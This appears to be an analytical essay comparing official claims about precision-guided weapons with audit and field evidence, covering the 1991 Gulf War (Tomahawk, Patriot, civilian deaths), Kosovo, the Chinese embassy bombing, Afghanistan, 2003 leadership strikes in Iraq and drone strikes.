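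The 98 per cent figure for the Tomahawk was correct but covered only the start of the flight, when 282 of the 288 missiles launched began cruising towards their targets. A joint study by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency examined 230 of them for damage. Its percentages remain classified, but GAO reported that about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit their targets. The hit rate therefore cannot have been much above half, against the Joint Chiefs' estimate of 85 per cent. The study also defined a hit generously, counting missiles that fell in the dirt and scattered a few fragments on the aim point. Intelligence officers had misidentified the function of five buildings used as aim points, an error that better guidance would not have corrected.

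### Height, cloud and "any weather"

Early in the war Iraqi guns and shoulder-fired missiles hit several low-flying aircraft, and Brigadier General Buster Glosson ordered most crews to stay above 12,000 to 15,000 feet. The Air Force's survey summed up the thinking as "No Iraqi target was worth an allied pilot or aircraft." The number of allied aircraft lost or damaged fell from 6.2 a day in the first five days to about 1.5 a day afterwards.

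Flying higher made bombing less accurate and targets harder to recognise. F/A-18 pilots, who were sometimes seven miles from the target when they attacked, said that even aircraft hangars looked tiny. Other pilots told GAO that they could not tell whether a vehicle was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been hit. This was tolerable over open desert, where Iraqi tanks sat in regular patterns for weeks, but the search for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers failed because of the same difficulty. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts the Air Force's admission that its attacks "never fully suppressed" them. GAO could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any.

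The region's weather during the war was the worst in 14 years. Clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the 43 days and more than three-quarters on nine. Infrared cameras, television sights and lasers worked badly or not at all through cloud, smoke, dust and humid air. Radar worked in these conditions, but crews could use it only to drop unguided bombs. In bad weather, crews were therefore more likely to cancel attacks or bomb less accurately.

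General Dynamics, the F-16's manufacturer, had said that the aircraft could carry out its missions "no matter what the weather", and Grumman had said that its A-6 bombers had been identifying and destroying targets "in any weather, day or night". GAO checked statements by seven companies in annual reports, brochures and advertisements, and found that each had made claims the data did not fully support. Some companies admitted relying on hearsay because they had so little information. The auditors thought that the Pentagon's statements about the same weapons were often no more accurate.

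### The replies

Some of the criticism of the audit was justified. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) that the auditors had averaged together every strike between one damage assessment and the next. An attack on the first night, against working defences, therefore counted the same as one weeks later. Frederick Frostic, another Pentagon official, said in the Associated Press's *Study Finds Flaws In Costly Weapons* that advanced weapons had gone against the toughest defences, so they could not be compared with older ones.

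These objections weaken GAO's conclusion that expensive aircraft were not generally more capable than cheap ones. Its comparison of the older F-111F with the F-117 was also flawed. On 49 targets that both attacked, the F-111F hit in 85 per cent of its strikes and the F-117 in 80 per cent. But the F-111F dropped about two bombs per strike and the F-117 about one, and a strike counted as a hit if any bomb hit. If each bomb's chance of hitting was independent, the F-111F's result implies that only about 60 per cent of its bombs hit. GAO acknowledged that it could not tell whether the extra bombs explained the difference.

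The magazine also reported an average of 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, compared with 176 bombs in Vietnam. The Air Force Secretary's figure for Vietnam was 300, which shows how loose these comparisons were. Even GAO's higher average of four bombs per target is a very large improvement on Vietnam. GAO's auditors wrote that the performance of some advanced systems "may well have been unprecedented".

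The Gulf War Air Power Survey gave both sides some support. It accepted the F-117's 80 per cent hit rate, counting 1,664 direct hits. It also supplied the strike database GAO used for its case, and it put cancelled and aborted sorties across the Air Force at about 8 per cent, far below the share of planned F-117 strikes in which no bomb was dropped. Only the narrower finding held up after the replies, that officials and companies had published figures their own records did not support. The Pentagon's main answer, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Problems Cited With Air Weapons Used in Gulf War*, was that satellite-guided weapons then in development would work in all weather.

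### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

About 80 of the Scuds that Iraq fired came down in or near Israel or Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews engaged about 44 of them, firing at least one missile at each. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) reviewed the dispute for a panel of the American Physical Society in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, and explained why a failure could look like a success on television. A Patriot exploded near its target and sprayed it with metal pellets, but one that found no target also blew itself up after a set delay. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, which made them tend to break apart as they fell. The warhead then came down among the debris, often with Patriots exploding nearby.

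| Date | Source | Patriot success rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 |
| March 1991 | Army | 96 per cent |
| May 1991 | Army | 69 per cent |
| February 1992 | Army's Patriot project manager | about 70 per cent |
| April 1992 | Army | 59 per cent |
| September 1992 | GAO | strong evidence for about 9 per cent |

Army units had run the Patriot without data recorders, apparently because they feared that recorders would make it malfunction. The Army therefore had to reconstruct each engagement from occasional printouts, crews' reports and craters. Richard Davis of GAO described the results to a House subcommittee in *Operation Desert Storm* (7 April 1992). The Patriot project manager had relied mainly on two sources. One was a spreadsheet based on telephone calls to units, some of which had reported destroying more warheads than there were incoming missiles. The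 other was a draft report by one engineer, who had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached the craters after people had filled them in. The report covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements and assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead whenever nobody had found damage on the ground, though some units had not looked. A photograph said to show a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

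The Army then revised its method and arrived at 59 per cent. *Operation Desert Storm*, a separate GAO report on the Patriot published in September 1992, examined the evidence for the warhead kills in which the Army had most confidence. Auditors counted evidence as strong if, for example, someone had recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, or radar had shown the Scud slowing sharply amid debris. The evidence was strong for about 9 per cent of engagements, or roughly four of the 44. For another 16 per cent, about seven engagements, the evidence was weaker, such as computer data showing that the Patriot had come close to the Scud. GAO did not conclude that the other Patriots had failed, because the records could prove neither success nor failure.

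Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, thought the Patriot's failure could be proved. He first pointed out that damage on the ground in Israel had been greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 per cent success rate. He and a colleague then studied news footage of the engagements. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) reported many clear misses and a few hits that had not destroyed the warhead. Postol told Congress that the true rate might be below 10 per cent and possibly zero.

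Experts whom GAO (1992) consulted called the videos unreliable because they lacked depth and were often of poor quality. A published rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, objected that the two researchers' criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of total failure. Sullivan and colleagues, the physicists on the American Physical Society panel, examined the technical objections in detail and found them "largely wanting". They concluded that the Army should have used the videos, but they did not calculate a success rate of their own.

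Evidence from Israel also supported the sceptics. Israeli teams had inspected impact sites quickly and systematically. In 1993 Moshe Arens and Dan Shomron, Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff, said on television that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel in about 16 engagements.

Part of the disagreement was about what counted as success. The Army's project manager counted a Patriot as successful if it destroyed or disabled a Scud's warhead or knocked it away from the defended area. According to Army officials, the Israelis counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. At the April 1992 hearing, an Army general explained that "intercepted" in Bush's claim meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch centred their account in *The Golem at Large* (1998) on this disagreement. They argued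 that experts could not settle whether the Patriot had succeeded by measuring better while some judged it by destroyed warheads and others by whether it had calmed the Israeli public and helped keep Israel out of the war.

Their argument explains why the quarrel lasted so long, but it doesn't settle whether each warhead exploded on the ground. Recorders and prompt inspections could have answered that for most engagements. Investigators fully explained only one failure, and they did it with such data. On 25 February 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours running continuously, the radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong place. Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had alerted the Army to a loss of accuracy.

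### The civilians

GAO measured damage to targets and did not count civilian deaths. Bush had made a claim about those deaths in May 1991, when he called the air strikes "the most effective, yet humane, in the history of warfare". The Pentagon repeated his words in its 1996 reply to the auditors.

The worst single loss of civilian life in the war occurred before dawn on 13 February 1991, when F-117s dropped two laser-guided bombs on a reinforced shelter in Amiriyah, a district of Baghdad. The bombs went through the roof and killed people who were sleeping there, many of them women and children. The death toll is usually given as more than 400, though Human Rights Watch's early estimate was 200 to 300. American officials said that the building was a military command post, but acknowledged knowing that it had been a civil defence shelter during Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. The bombs hit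 their aim point, but the Americans were wrong about who was inside. Human Rights Watch argued that even if the building's use had changed, the attackers should have given a warning before treating it as a military target. After the strike, American commanders sharply cut back the bombing of central Baghdad.

Guided bombs also killed civilians by missing. On 14 February a British aircraft attacked a bridge in Falluja, west of Baghdad, and a laser-guided bomb went astray and hit a market. It killed dozens of people and, by some accounts, more than 100. Human Rights Watch, which relied largely on interviews with people who had fled to Jordan, criticised attacks on bridges in towns during the day, when crossings and markets were full.

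Human Rights Watch estimated that allied bombs and missiles killed at most perhaps 2,500 to 3,000 civilians. The Iraqi government, which had reason to exaggerate, claimed about 2,300. The Pentagon published no estimate, so an undercount factor cannot be calculated.

If these numbers are roughly right, Bush's claim had some basis on direct deaths. American aircraft dropped 85 per cent of the daily tonnage they had averaged over Germany and Japan in the Second World War, and the death toll was far lower. Guidance explains only part of the difference, since 92 per cent of the munitions were unguided. The choice of targets mattered at least as much. In the 38 days before the ground offensive, aircraft carried out some 37,500 strikes in areas where Iraqi troops were dug in, mostly away from towns.

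Many more civilians may have died after the bombing stopped. GAO counted the attack on Iraq's electricity supply as one of the campaign's clear successes because it brought down the national grid. Without electricity, water treatment and sewage pumps failed, hospitals could not work properly, and disease spread. The American demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated in 1993 that the war killed about 3,500 civilians directly and that its health effects killed about 111,000 more people by the end of 1991.

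Both of Daponte's figures are contested. In 1992, as a demographer at the US Census Bureau, she had estimated 13,000 direct civilian deaths and 70,000 deaths from the health effects. The bureau moved to dismiss her after that estimate became public, then backed down. John Heidenrich, a former military intelligence analyst, estimated fewer than 1,000 direct civilian deaths.

The larger figure is less certain. Such estimates depend heavily on household surveys of child deaths, and surveys after 2003 did not find the large and lasting rise that surveys in the 1990s had reported. Deaths may still have peaked briefly in 1991, but international sanctions had been cutting Iraq's imports since August 1990, and the government crushed uprisings in the south and north in March 1991. A count of excess deaths can't separate people who died because a bomb had destroyed a power station from those who died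 because spare parts and medicine never arrived.

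## 1999 to 2003: Kosovo, Afghanistan and the invasion of Iraq

The satellite-guided weapons that the Pentagon had promised after the Gulf War went into combat in 1999. The most important was the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates using motion sensors and Global Positioning System (GPS) signals. Unlike a laser-guided bomb, it works even when cloud hides the ground from the crew. Its published circular error probable (CEP) is 13 metres, somewhat worse than a laser-guided bomb's.

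A JDAM flies to its programmed coordinates regardless of what is there. Someone must first locate the target and record its position correctly, and the crew may be unable to notice a mistake.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, part of its December 2003 study of the invasion of Iraq, guided weapons rose from 8 per cent of the bombs dropped in the 1991 Gulf War to about a third in Yugoslavia in 1999 and about 65 per cent in both Afghanistan and Iraq. The 68 per cent figure for Iraq includes guided cluster bombs, which Human Rights Watch excluded because they scatter over a wide area. The share grew mainly because air forces dropped far fewer unguided bombs. By the same count, the allies used slightly more guided weapons in 1991 than in 2003.

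### Counting tanks in Kosovo

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The campaign lasted 78 days, and NATO sent in no ground troops until it was over. On 10 June Defense Secretary William Cohen said that the bombing had destroyed more than half of the Yugoslav artillery in Kosovo and more than a third of the armoured vehicles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Serb general said six days later that his army had lost only 13 tanks.

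General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, sent a team to look for the wrecks, and other staff checked pilots' reports against video, aerial photographs and interviews.

| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Ground survey, published by Newsweek in May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
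| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared stocks, 1999 to 2000 | 9 | 20 | 15 |

Clark called the September totals "pretty close" to the first ones, CBS News reported. But Cohen had spoken of equipment destroyed, while NATO was now counting "successful strikes". A strike counted as successful if a pilot had dropped a weapon on what looked like a valid target and at least two sources supported the report.

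The Independent gave the breakdown for tanks, a category in which NATO included self-propelled guns. Pilots had reported 181 strikes. Investigators accepted 93 of them, 26 based on destroyed vehicles found on the ground and 67 on other evidence. They rejected 19 reports as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. Self-propelled guns probably account for the difference between NATO's 26 wrecks and Newsweek's 14.

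The dispute was therefore about the 67 vehicles with no wreck. Brigadier General John Corley, who ran the assessment, said that the Yugoslavs had quickly towed damaged equipment away. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* defended the total, noting that 200 people had worked on the assessment around the clock for nine weeks. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, gives several reasons for doubt. The ground team found no drag marks. The Yugoslavs had few vehicles able to move a disabled tank, and little reason to risk an air attack to recover scrap. Their units also left Kosovo in good order, with large amounts of undamaged equipment.

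Yugoslavia's tank stocks provide a check on Cohen's claim, much as North Vietnam's imports did when the CIA compared them with truck claims. Under an arms control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 a year later. It compiled these figures itself, and they would still include damaged tanks that mechanics had repaired. The figure of 93 may therefore be a fair count of tanks that bombs hit or landed near, but a poor guide to how many Yugoslavia lost. Cohen's figure for tanks destroyed was probably several times too high.

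Cloud covered at least half the sky for 72 per cent of the Kosovo campaign, and NATO kept most pilots at medium altitude, out of reach of anti-aircraft guns and small missiles. Yugoslav troops hid under trees and in villages. Pilots struggled to find tanks and had to distinguish army convoys from columns of refugees.

### Counting civilians in Kosovo

Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre told a House committee in July 1999 that the accuracy of NATO's bombing campaign was "unprecedented in history" (*Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999). NATO had dropped more than 24,000 bombs and missiles on over 900 targets, and Hamre knew of 30 cases of unintended damage. In ten, the weapon hit the right target but also killed civilians, as when a passenger train reached a railway bridge just before the bomb did. Three were mistakes in identifying the target, two were mechanical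 failures, and one was the bombing of the Chinese embassy. The Pentagon had not yet explained the other 14.

In February 2000 Human Rights Watch published a list of 90 incidents in which NATO had killed civilians. The organization had built a database during the war from military statements and Yugoslav media, and in August 1999 it sent a team to Serbia and Montenegro for 20 days. The team inspected 42 of the sites and interviewed witnesses. Human Rights Watch left out eight reported incidents because it could not verify them or because the dead were soldiers or paramilitaries. It estimated that between 488 and 527 civilians had died, and it knew the names of all the victims in 69 of the incidents.

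The method also corrected Yugoslav exaggerations. Yugoslavia claimed between 1,200 and 5,000 civilian deaths. It blamed NATO for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison in Kosovo, but Human Rights Watch found that bombs killed about 23 people there and that guards and security forces then executed at least 76 prisoners.

American officials acknowledged 20 to 30 incidents, so they undercounted them by a factor of 3 to 4.5, and they gave no total for deaths. The true factor may be a little higher, since Human Rights Watch accepted that its evidence might be incomplete.

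Better guidance would not have prevented many of the worst incidents. Twelve incidents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths, and five of the ten deadliest were attacks on presumed military convoys or on transport routes. On 14 April, pilots killed 73 people on the road between Djakovica and Decane. There is some evidence that Yugoslav forces had used displaced people as shields at the village of Korisa, where 87 died. NATO used only guided weapons against Belgrade, yet the capital had as many fatal incidents as any other city. Human Rights Watch (2000) attributed more than half of the deaths to attacks on targets it considered illegitimate or questionable, such as the headquarters of Serbian state television.

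NATO changed its rules as civilian deaths mounted. After the April convoy attacks, it told pilots not to strike military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. After a midday bombing killed people on a bridge at Varvarin, it stopped daytime attacks on bridges. The White House ordered American forces to stop using cluster bombs, which had killed 90 to 150 civilians.

The RAND study concluded that NATO had caused remarkably little collateral damage for the number of strikes. The count of 90 incidents supports this, since it amounts to about one for every hundred of the more than 9,300 strike sorties. Officials were right that the rate was low, but they had missed at least two-thirds of the incidents.

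### The Chinese embassy

On the night of 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound JDAMs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 members of the embassy staff. The bombs hit where the crew had aimed them and damaged no other building.

The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering explained the mistake to the Chinese government in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. Intelligence officers had the agency's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of their three maps showed the agency. One officer estimated its position with a land navigation method taught to soldiers. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses on a street about a mile to the east,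 drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets. The estimate was off by about 300 metres, or 23 times the bomb's CEP.

In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet described several checks that should have caught the error. The agency held three meetings about the target without discussing how the officer had located it. Nothing in the file warned that the position was an estimate, so military reviewers took it as exact. They compared the coordinates with a database, but mapping analysts had entered the same coordinates there, so the two were bound to agree.

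The databases of places to avoid were also wrong, listing the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. Satellite pictures showed no flag or seal on the new building. American officials had visited it several times and its address was in the phone book, but nobody had updated the databases, which Tenet said existed "to catalog targets not non-targets".

One intelligence officer, who had heard of the plan by chance, remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts. He then left for a training course. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. He called again, but the bomber was already on its way. Officers in Naples later said they had understood him to mean that the building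 was still a legitimate target.

Hamre told Congress that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9 percent of them, or all but one of about 900. But this counted only known errors. The embassy bombing was widely reported because of the building it hit. If the estimated location had been an empty office block, the Pentagon might never have learned of the mistake.

Swan (2000) reported for Voice of America that the CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six others. Many people in China did not believe the explanation. The Observer and Politiken, citing unnamed NATO officers, reported in 1999 that the strike had been deliberate. FAIR, an American media watchdog, noted that NATO never bombed the supply agency afterwards, despite its supposed importance. But a reporter who had investigated the bombing told Columbia Journalism Review that nobody had since been able to confirm the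 two newspapers' allegation. The official account, in which a series of people each relied on the one before, is more likely.

### Afghanistan: more deaths per bomb

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. In December, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that no nation in history had done more to avoid civilian deaths.

Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives tested this in January 2002 by comparing civilian deaths per weapon in Afghanistan and Kosovo. He estimated that about 12,000 bombs and missiles had killed 1,000 to 1,300 civilians in Afghanistan by the end of 2001. In Kosovo, about 23,000 had killed some 500. That is one death for every nine to 12 weapons in Afghanistan and one for every 46 in Kosovo. The rate in Afghanistan was roughly four times as high, even though the share of guided weapons had about doubled.

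Conetta attributed the increase mainly to the war's aims. NATO had been trying to make a government give in, and much of what it bombed was fixed and well mapped. The United States was trying to destroy the Taliban and al-Qaeda and kill their leaders, so it attacked houses, villages and vehicles, often on tips from local informants with their own interests. Conetta also pointed to the heavier use of satellite-guided bombs, which are less accurate than laser-guided ones.

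On 5 December 2001 a JDAM sent to the wrong coordinates in Afghanistan killed eight American and allied Afghan fighters and injured Hamid Karzai, the country's future president. The Washington Post later reported that an air controller had changed the battery in a GPS receiver, which then reset to show its own position, and that the controller had passed on that position as the target.

The Afghan death toll is the weak part of the comparison. Conetta worked from press reports, mostly Western ones, and discounted those that seemed unreliable. Few journalists could reach the sites, and the Taliban had reason to exaggerate. The Kosovo figure rests on better evidence, since it came from site visits and lists of names. In February 2002 the Associated Press put the Afghan toll lower, at 500 to 600 deaths, which would make the rate about twice Kosovo's rather than four times.

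The two rates would be equal only if the Afghan toll were about 260, half the Associated Press's estimate. The rate therefore very probably rose, but by an unknown amount. The average bomb may also have been heavier in Afghanistan, which would explain part of the increase.

### Iraq: the strikes on leaders

The United States planned its air war against Iraq with much more care for civilians. A senior official at Central Command, which ran the war, told Human Rights Watch that planners reviewed strikes for civilian harm "with excruciating pain". Software estimated the likely deaths for each planned target and helped planners choose the bomb, the fuse, and the angle and time of the strike. Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Human Rights Watch's investigators, who spent a month in Iraq, agreed that the process had worked well for most planned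 targets. They learned of only one case in which an aircraft had mistakenly hit a civilian vehicle, whereas in Yugoslavia aircraft had attacked several convoys.

American forces launched 50 hurried strikes on leaders, often based on calls from Thuraya satellite phones, which contained GPS chips. None killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes in detail.

| Date (2003) | Place | Intended target | Civilians killed | What became of the target |
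|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Al-Dura farm, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | 1 | Captured in December |
| 5 April | Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid ("Chemical Ali") | 17 | Captured in August |
| 7 April | Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | about 18 | Captured in December |
| 8 April | Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | 6 | Captured about a week later |

The strike on al-Mansur came 45 minutes after intelligence officers learned that Saddam might be there. A Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that this had left too little time for a proper estimate of civilian harm. Four 2,000-pound JDAMs left what Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff called "essentially a hole in the ground". Each bomb had a CEP of 13 metres, but the manufacturer of the phones claimed only that they could fix a position to within 100 metres.

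Suppose the caller was equally likely to be anywhere within that 100-metre radius, and the bomb landed exactly at the centre. Conetta (2017), in *‘Precision warfare’*, says a 2,000-pound bomb kills or destroys almost everything within 35 metres. The chance that the caller was in that zone is (35/100)², or about 12 per cent. For a 500-pound bomb, with a radius of 20 metres, it is 4 per cent. A more accurate bomb would not improve these odds, but a reliable informant could, by narrowing the area where the caller might be. American forces did use informants, but those behind at least three of the four strikes appear to have been wrong.

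Fifty failures in a row are strong evidence that the method was poor. If each strike had had a one in ten chance of killing its target, the chance of 50 straight failures would have been about 1 in 200. Central Command could have seen this as the failures mounted, but a senior official there called its battle damage assessment "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. In May 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney still said he thought the al-Mansur strike had killed Saddam.

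The total number of civilians who died in the 50 strikes is unknown. Multiplying the average of the four by 50 would give more than 500, but Human Rights Watch chose sites where it knew that people had died. Two other attacks, which killed 49 civilians between them, may also have been aimed at leaders. A Pentagon official, who had not yet read the study, told VOA that killing commanders could shorten a war, and that civilian casualties had been lower than expected. The first point is reasonable in principle, though it cannot justify a method that never worked. (Armed Predator drones, whose operators could watch the target, had a better record and are the subject of the next section.)

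According to Human Rights Watch (2006), cluster munitions used in populated areas caused more civilian casualties than these strikes or any other coalition action during the invasion, and ground forces fired most of the munitions responsible. In 2009, Madelyn Hicks and colleagues published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine of 60,481 violent civilian deaths in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, using data from Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles deaths from press and official reports.

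Gunmen who captured and then executed people caused a third of the deaths, and most of those victims were men. In air attacks, 46 per cent of the victims whose sex was known were female, and 39 per cent of those whose age was known were children. The shares for mortars, which are unguided, were similar, at 44 and 42 per cent. These figures may be somewhat high, because reporters are more likely to mention that a victim was a child. The similarity between air attacks and mortars makes sense, because a bomb that hits the intended house still kills whoever is inside.

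### Compared with earlier wars

Defenders of these campaigns can point to far worse ones, and deaths per ton of bombs allow a rough comparison. The death toll for Germany ranges from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's minimum to the highest later estimates, and the North Vietnamese government supplied the count for December 1972. The tonnage for Yugoslavia and Afghanistan assumes an average weapon weight of half a ton.

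| Campaign | Tons of bombs | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Second World War | about 1.35 million | 305,000 to 600,000 | 230 to 440 |
| Tokyo, one night in March 1945 | about 1,700 | 80,000 to 100,000 | about 50,000 |
| North Vietnam, 1965 to 1968 | about 640,000 | about 52,000 | 80 |
| Hanoi and Haiphong, December 1972 | about 20,000 | about 1,600 | 80 |
| Iraq, 1991 | about 88,500 | 2,500 to 3,000 | 30 |
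| Yugoslavia, 1999 | about 12,000 | about 500 | 40 |
| Afghanistan, October to December 2001 | about 6,000 | 500 to 1,300 | 80 to 220 |

Civilian deaths per ton of bombs in Iraq in 1991 and in Yugoslavia were a small fraction of the rate in Germany and about half the rate in North Vietnam. Afghanistan does not fit the pattern, although its rate would halve if the average bomb there weighed a ton. The comparison omits Iraq in 2003 because nobody counted deaths from bombing separately from the invasion's other deaths.

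Deaths per ton fell partly because of guidance and partly because air forces stopped trying to burn whole districts, as they had in Tokyo and many German cities. Ending that policy saved more lives than any bombsight could have. But deaths per ton understate what guidance achieved. If a guided attack needs a tenth of the bombs and kills the same number of people per ton, it kills a tenth as many people. This is the best argument for precision weapons, provided attackers do not use them for riskier strikes.

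Critics of the bombing have also far overestimated deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists claims of 15,000 civilian deaths in the 1991 war from Greenpeace and 300,000 from another source, both far above Human Rights Watch's estimate. In November 2002 the British health charity Medact forecast that a war in Iraq could kill between 48,000 and more than 260,000 people during the fighting and the three months after it. The invasion killed far fewer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the Associated Press documented 3,240 civilian deaths in the first month from the records of about half of Iraq's hospitals. The newspaper's own survey found at least 1,700 in Baghdad over five weeks. Violence over the following years killed more than 100,000 civilians, most of them killed by Iraqi armed groups.

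The Pentagon never said how many civilian deaths it had expected or how many it thought had occurred, so its statement that the toll was lower than expected cannot be checked. In December 2003 Iraq's health ministry, then under the American-led occupation, ordered its staff to stop counting civilian deaths and withhold the figures they already had.

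## 2002 to 2016: drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Afghanistan

The 2003 strikes on Iraq's leaders failed largely because nobody could see who was in the buildings. Armed drones seemed likely to solve that problem. The CIA began working with drones in 2000 and armed them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 3 November 2002 it used one in Yemen for the first American targeted killing outside a war zone. Strikes on Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, began in 2004 and became frequent in 2008.

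### Watching before firing

The Predator and Reaper, the main armed drones, can circle a target for hours while their crews watch live video from a distant control room. The crews are in no danger and under less pressure to fire. Colonel David Sullivan, an Air Force pilot who had flown both drones and traditional aircraft, said that an F-117 and a Reaper carry the same 500-pound bomb, but the Reaper "has been sitting for hours on target". Drones also fire the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile designed for helicopters, with a warhead of only about 20 pounds.

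In *CIA Is Disputed on Civilian Toll in Drone Strikes*, Truthout's reprint of an August 2011 New York Times article, officials described how the CIA planned strikes and identified the dead. Operators watched a target for hours or days to learn its "pattern of life", and software modelled the area the blast would cover. After the strike, they watched people pull the dead and wounded from the rubble, then followed the funerals. Informants and intercepted calls helped them work out who had died. Operators could also divert a missile after firing. In one strike, a civilian appeared near a car full of militants, so the operator steered the missile into open ground and hit the car minutes later.

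All this should reduce the two largest causes of civilian deaths, mistaken identity and unseen bystanders. How much it helped crews identify people depended on the kind of strike. In a "personality strike" the target was a known person, usually on a list that officials had reviewed. In a "signature strike" the crew attacked unidentified people because their behaviour resembled that of militants. President George W. Bush relaxed the rules in early 2008 to allow such strikes, for example on convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders.

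Signature strikes are risky where militants are rare and many other people behave like them. In a hypothetical example, a crew watches 1,000 groups of armed men, 50 of them militant, and the signature fits 90 per cent of the militant groups and 5 per cent of the others. The crew would pick out 45 militant groups and about 48 harmless ones. Men in the tribal areas commonly carried weapons, and watching more video would not have helped a crew that was looking for the wrong signs.

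### "Not a single collateral death"

At first, officials gave running totals anonymously. Zenko, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, collected three for Pakistan in *How Many Civilians Are Killed by U.S. Drones?* In April 2009 an official said that drones had killed more than 400 enemy fighters and just over 20 civilians. By May 2010 the figures were more than 500 and under 30, and by August 2011 about 2,000 and close to 50. The increase between the first two totals implies up to one civilian death for every ten or so additional fighters killed, and the increase between the last two implies only about one for every 75. Zenko found this difference implausible.

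On 29 June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's chief counter-terrorism adviser, said in a speech at Johns Hopkins University that "nearly for the past year there hasn't been a single collateral death". He credited "the exceptional proficiency, precision of the capabilities" that the United States had developed.

Less than three weeks later, the London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism disputed the claim. Its report *US claims of ‘no civilian deaths’ are untrue* (2011) examined 116 strikes in Pakistan between 23 August 2010 and the day of the speech. It found that ten of the strikes had killed 45 to 56 civilians, including six children, and that another 15 needed investigation. By 2013 the Bureau had raised its estimate for the period to 76 civilian deaths, partly because of research by the Associated Press and by Stanford and New York universities.

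A senior official called the list "wildly inaccurate" but offered no evidence. The two sides' accounts of a strike sometimes differed widely. An American official said a strike on 6 May 2011 hit a pickup truck and killed nine militants. The Bureau's reporters said the missiles hit a religious school, a restaurant and a house, killing 12 militants and six civilians, whom they named.

Even supporters of the drone campaign doubted the claim. Bill Roggio, editor of the Long War Journal, a website that tracks the strikes, called it "absurd" because militants lived among families and neighbours. Sullivan, who thought drones much safer than traditional aircraft, also said that zero did not sound like reality. If each strike had a 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian, the chance that 116 strikes would kill none is about 1 in 380. Zero deaths would be unsurprising only if about one strike in 100,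 or fewer, killed a civilian.

The deadliest strike of the period killed about 42 people at Datta Khel in North Waziristan on 17 March 2011. They had gathered for a jirga, a tribal meeting, to settle a mining dispute. Woods (2013), who led the Bureau's drone project, reported that most of the dead were elders and local police, with a few Taliban among them. Pakistan's government protested to the American ambassador, who passed its concerns to the top of the administration three months before Brennan spoke. An anonymous official defended the attack as a strike on heavily armed men who had behaved like militants.

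Brennan changed his wording twice. In August 2011 he said that the government "has not found credible evidence of collateral deaths" outside Afghanistan and Iraq. In April 2012 he said he had meant only that "we had no information about a single civilian, a noncombatant being killed". Both statements were about what the government knew, which made them much easier to defend than a claim that nobody had died. Even so, the 2012 version was probably false. Leaked CIA records list at least one civilian casualty in April 2011, according to Reprieve, a legal charity that represents victims' families.

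### "Near-certainty"

On 23 May 2013 Obama announced that before any strike there must be "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured". The rule did not apply in "areas of active hostilities", which included Afghanistan and later Iraq and Syria. Near-certainty was a forecast, so it can be checked against the outcomes of strikes. If it means at least 95 per cent confidence, no more than one strike in 20 should kill a civilian.

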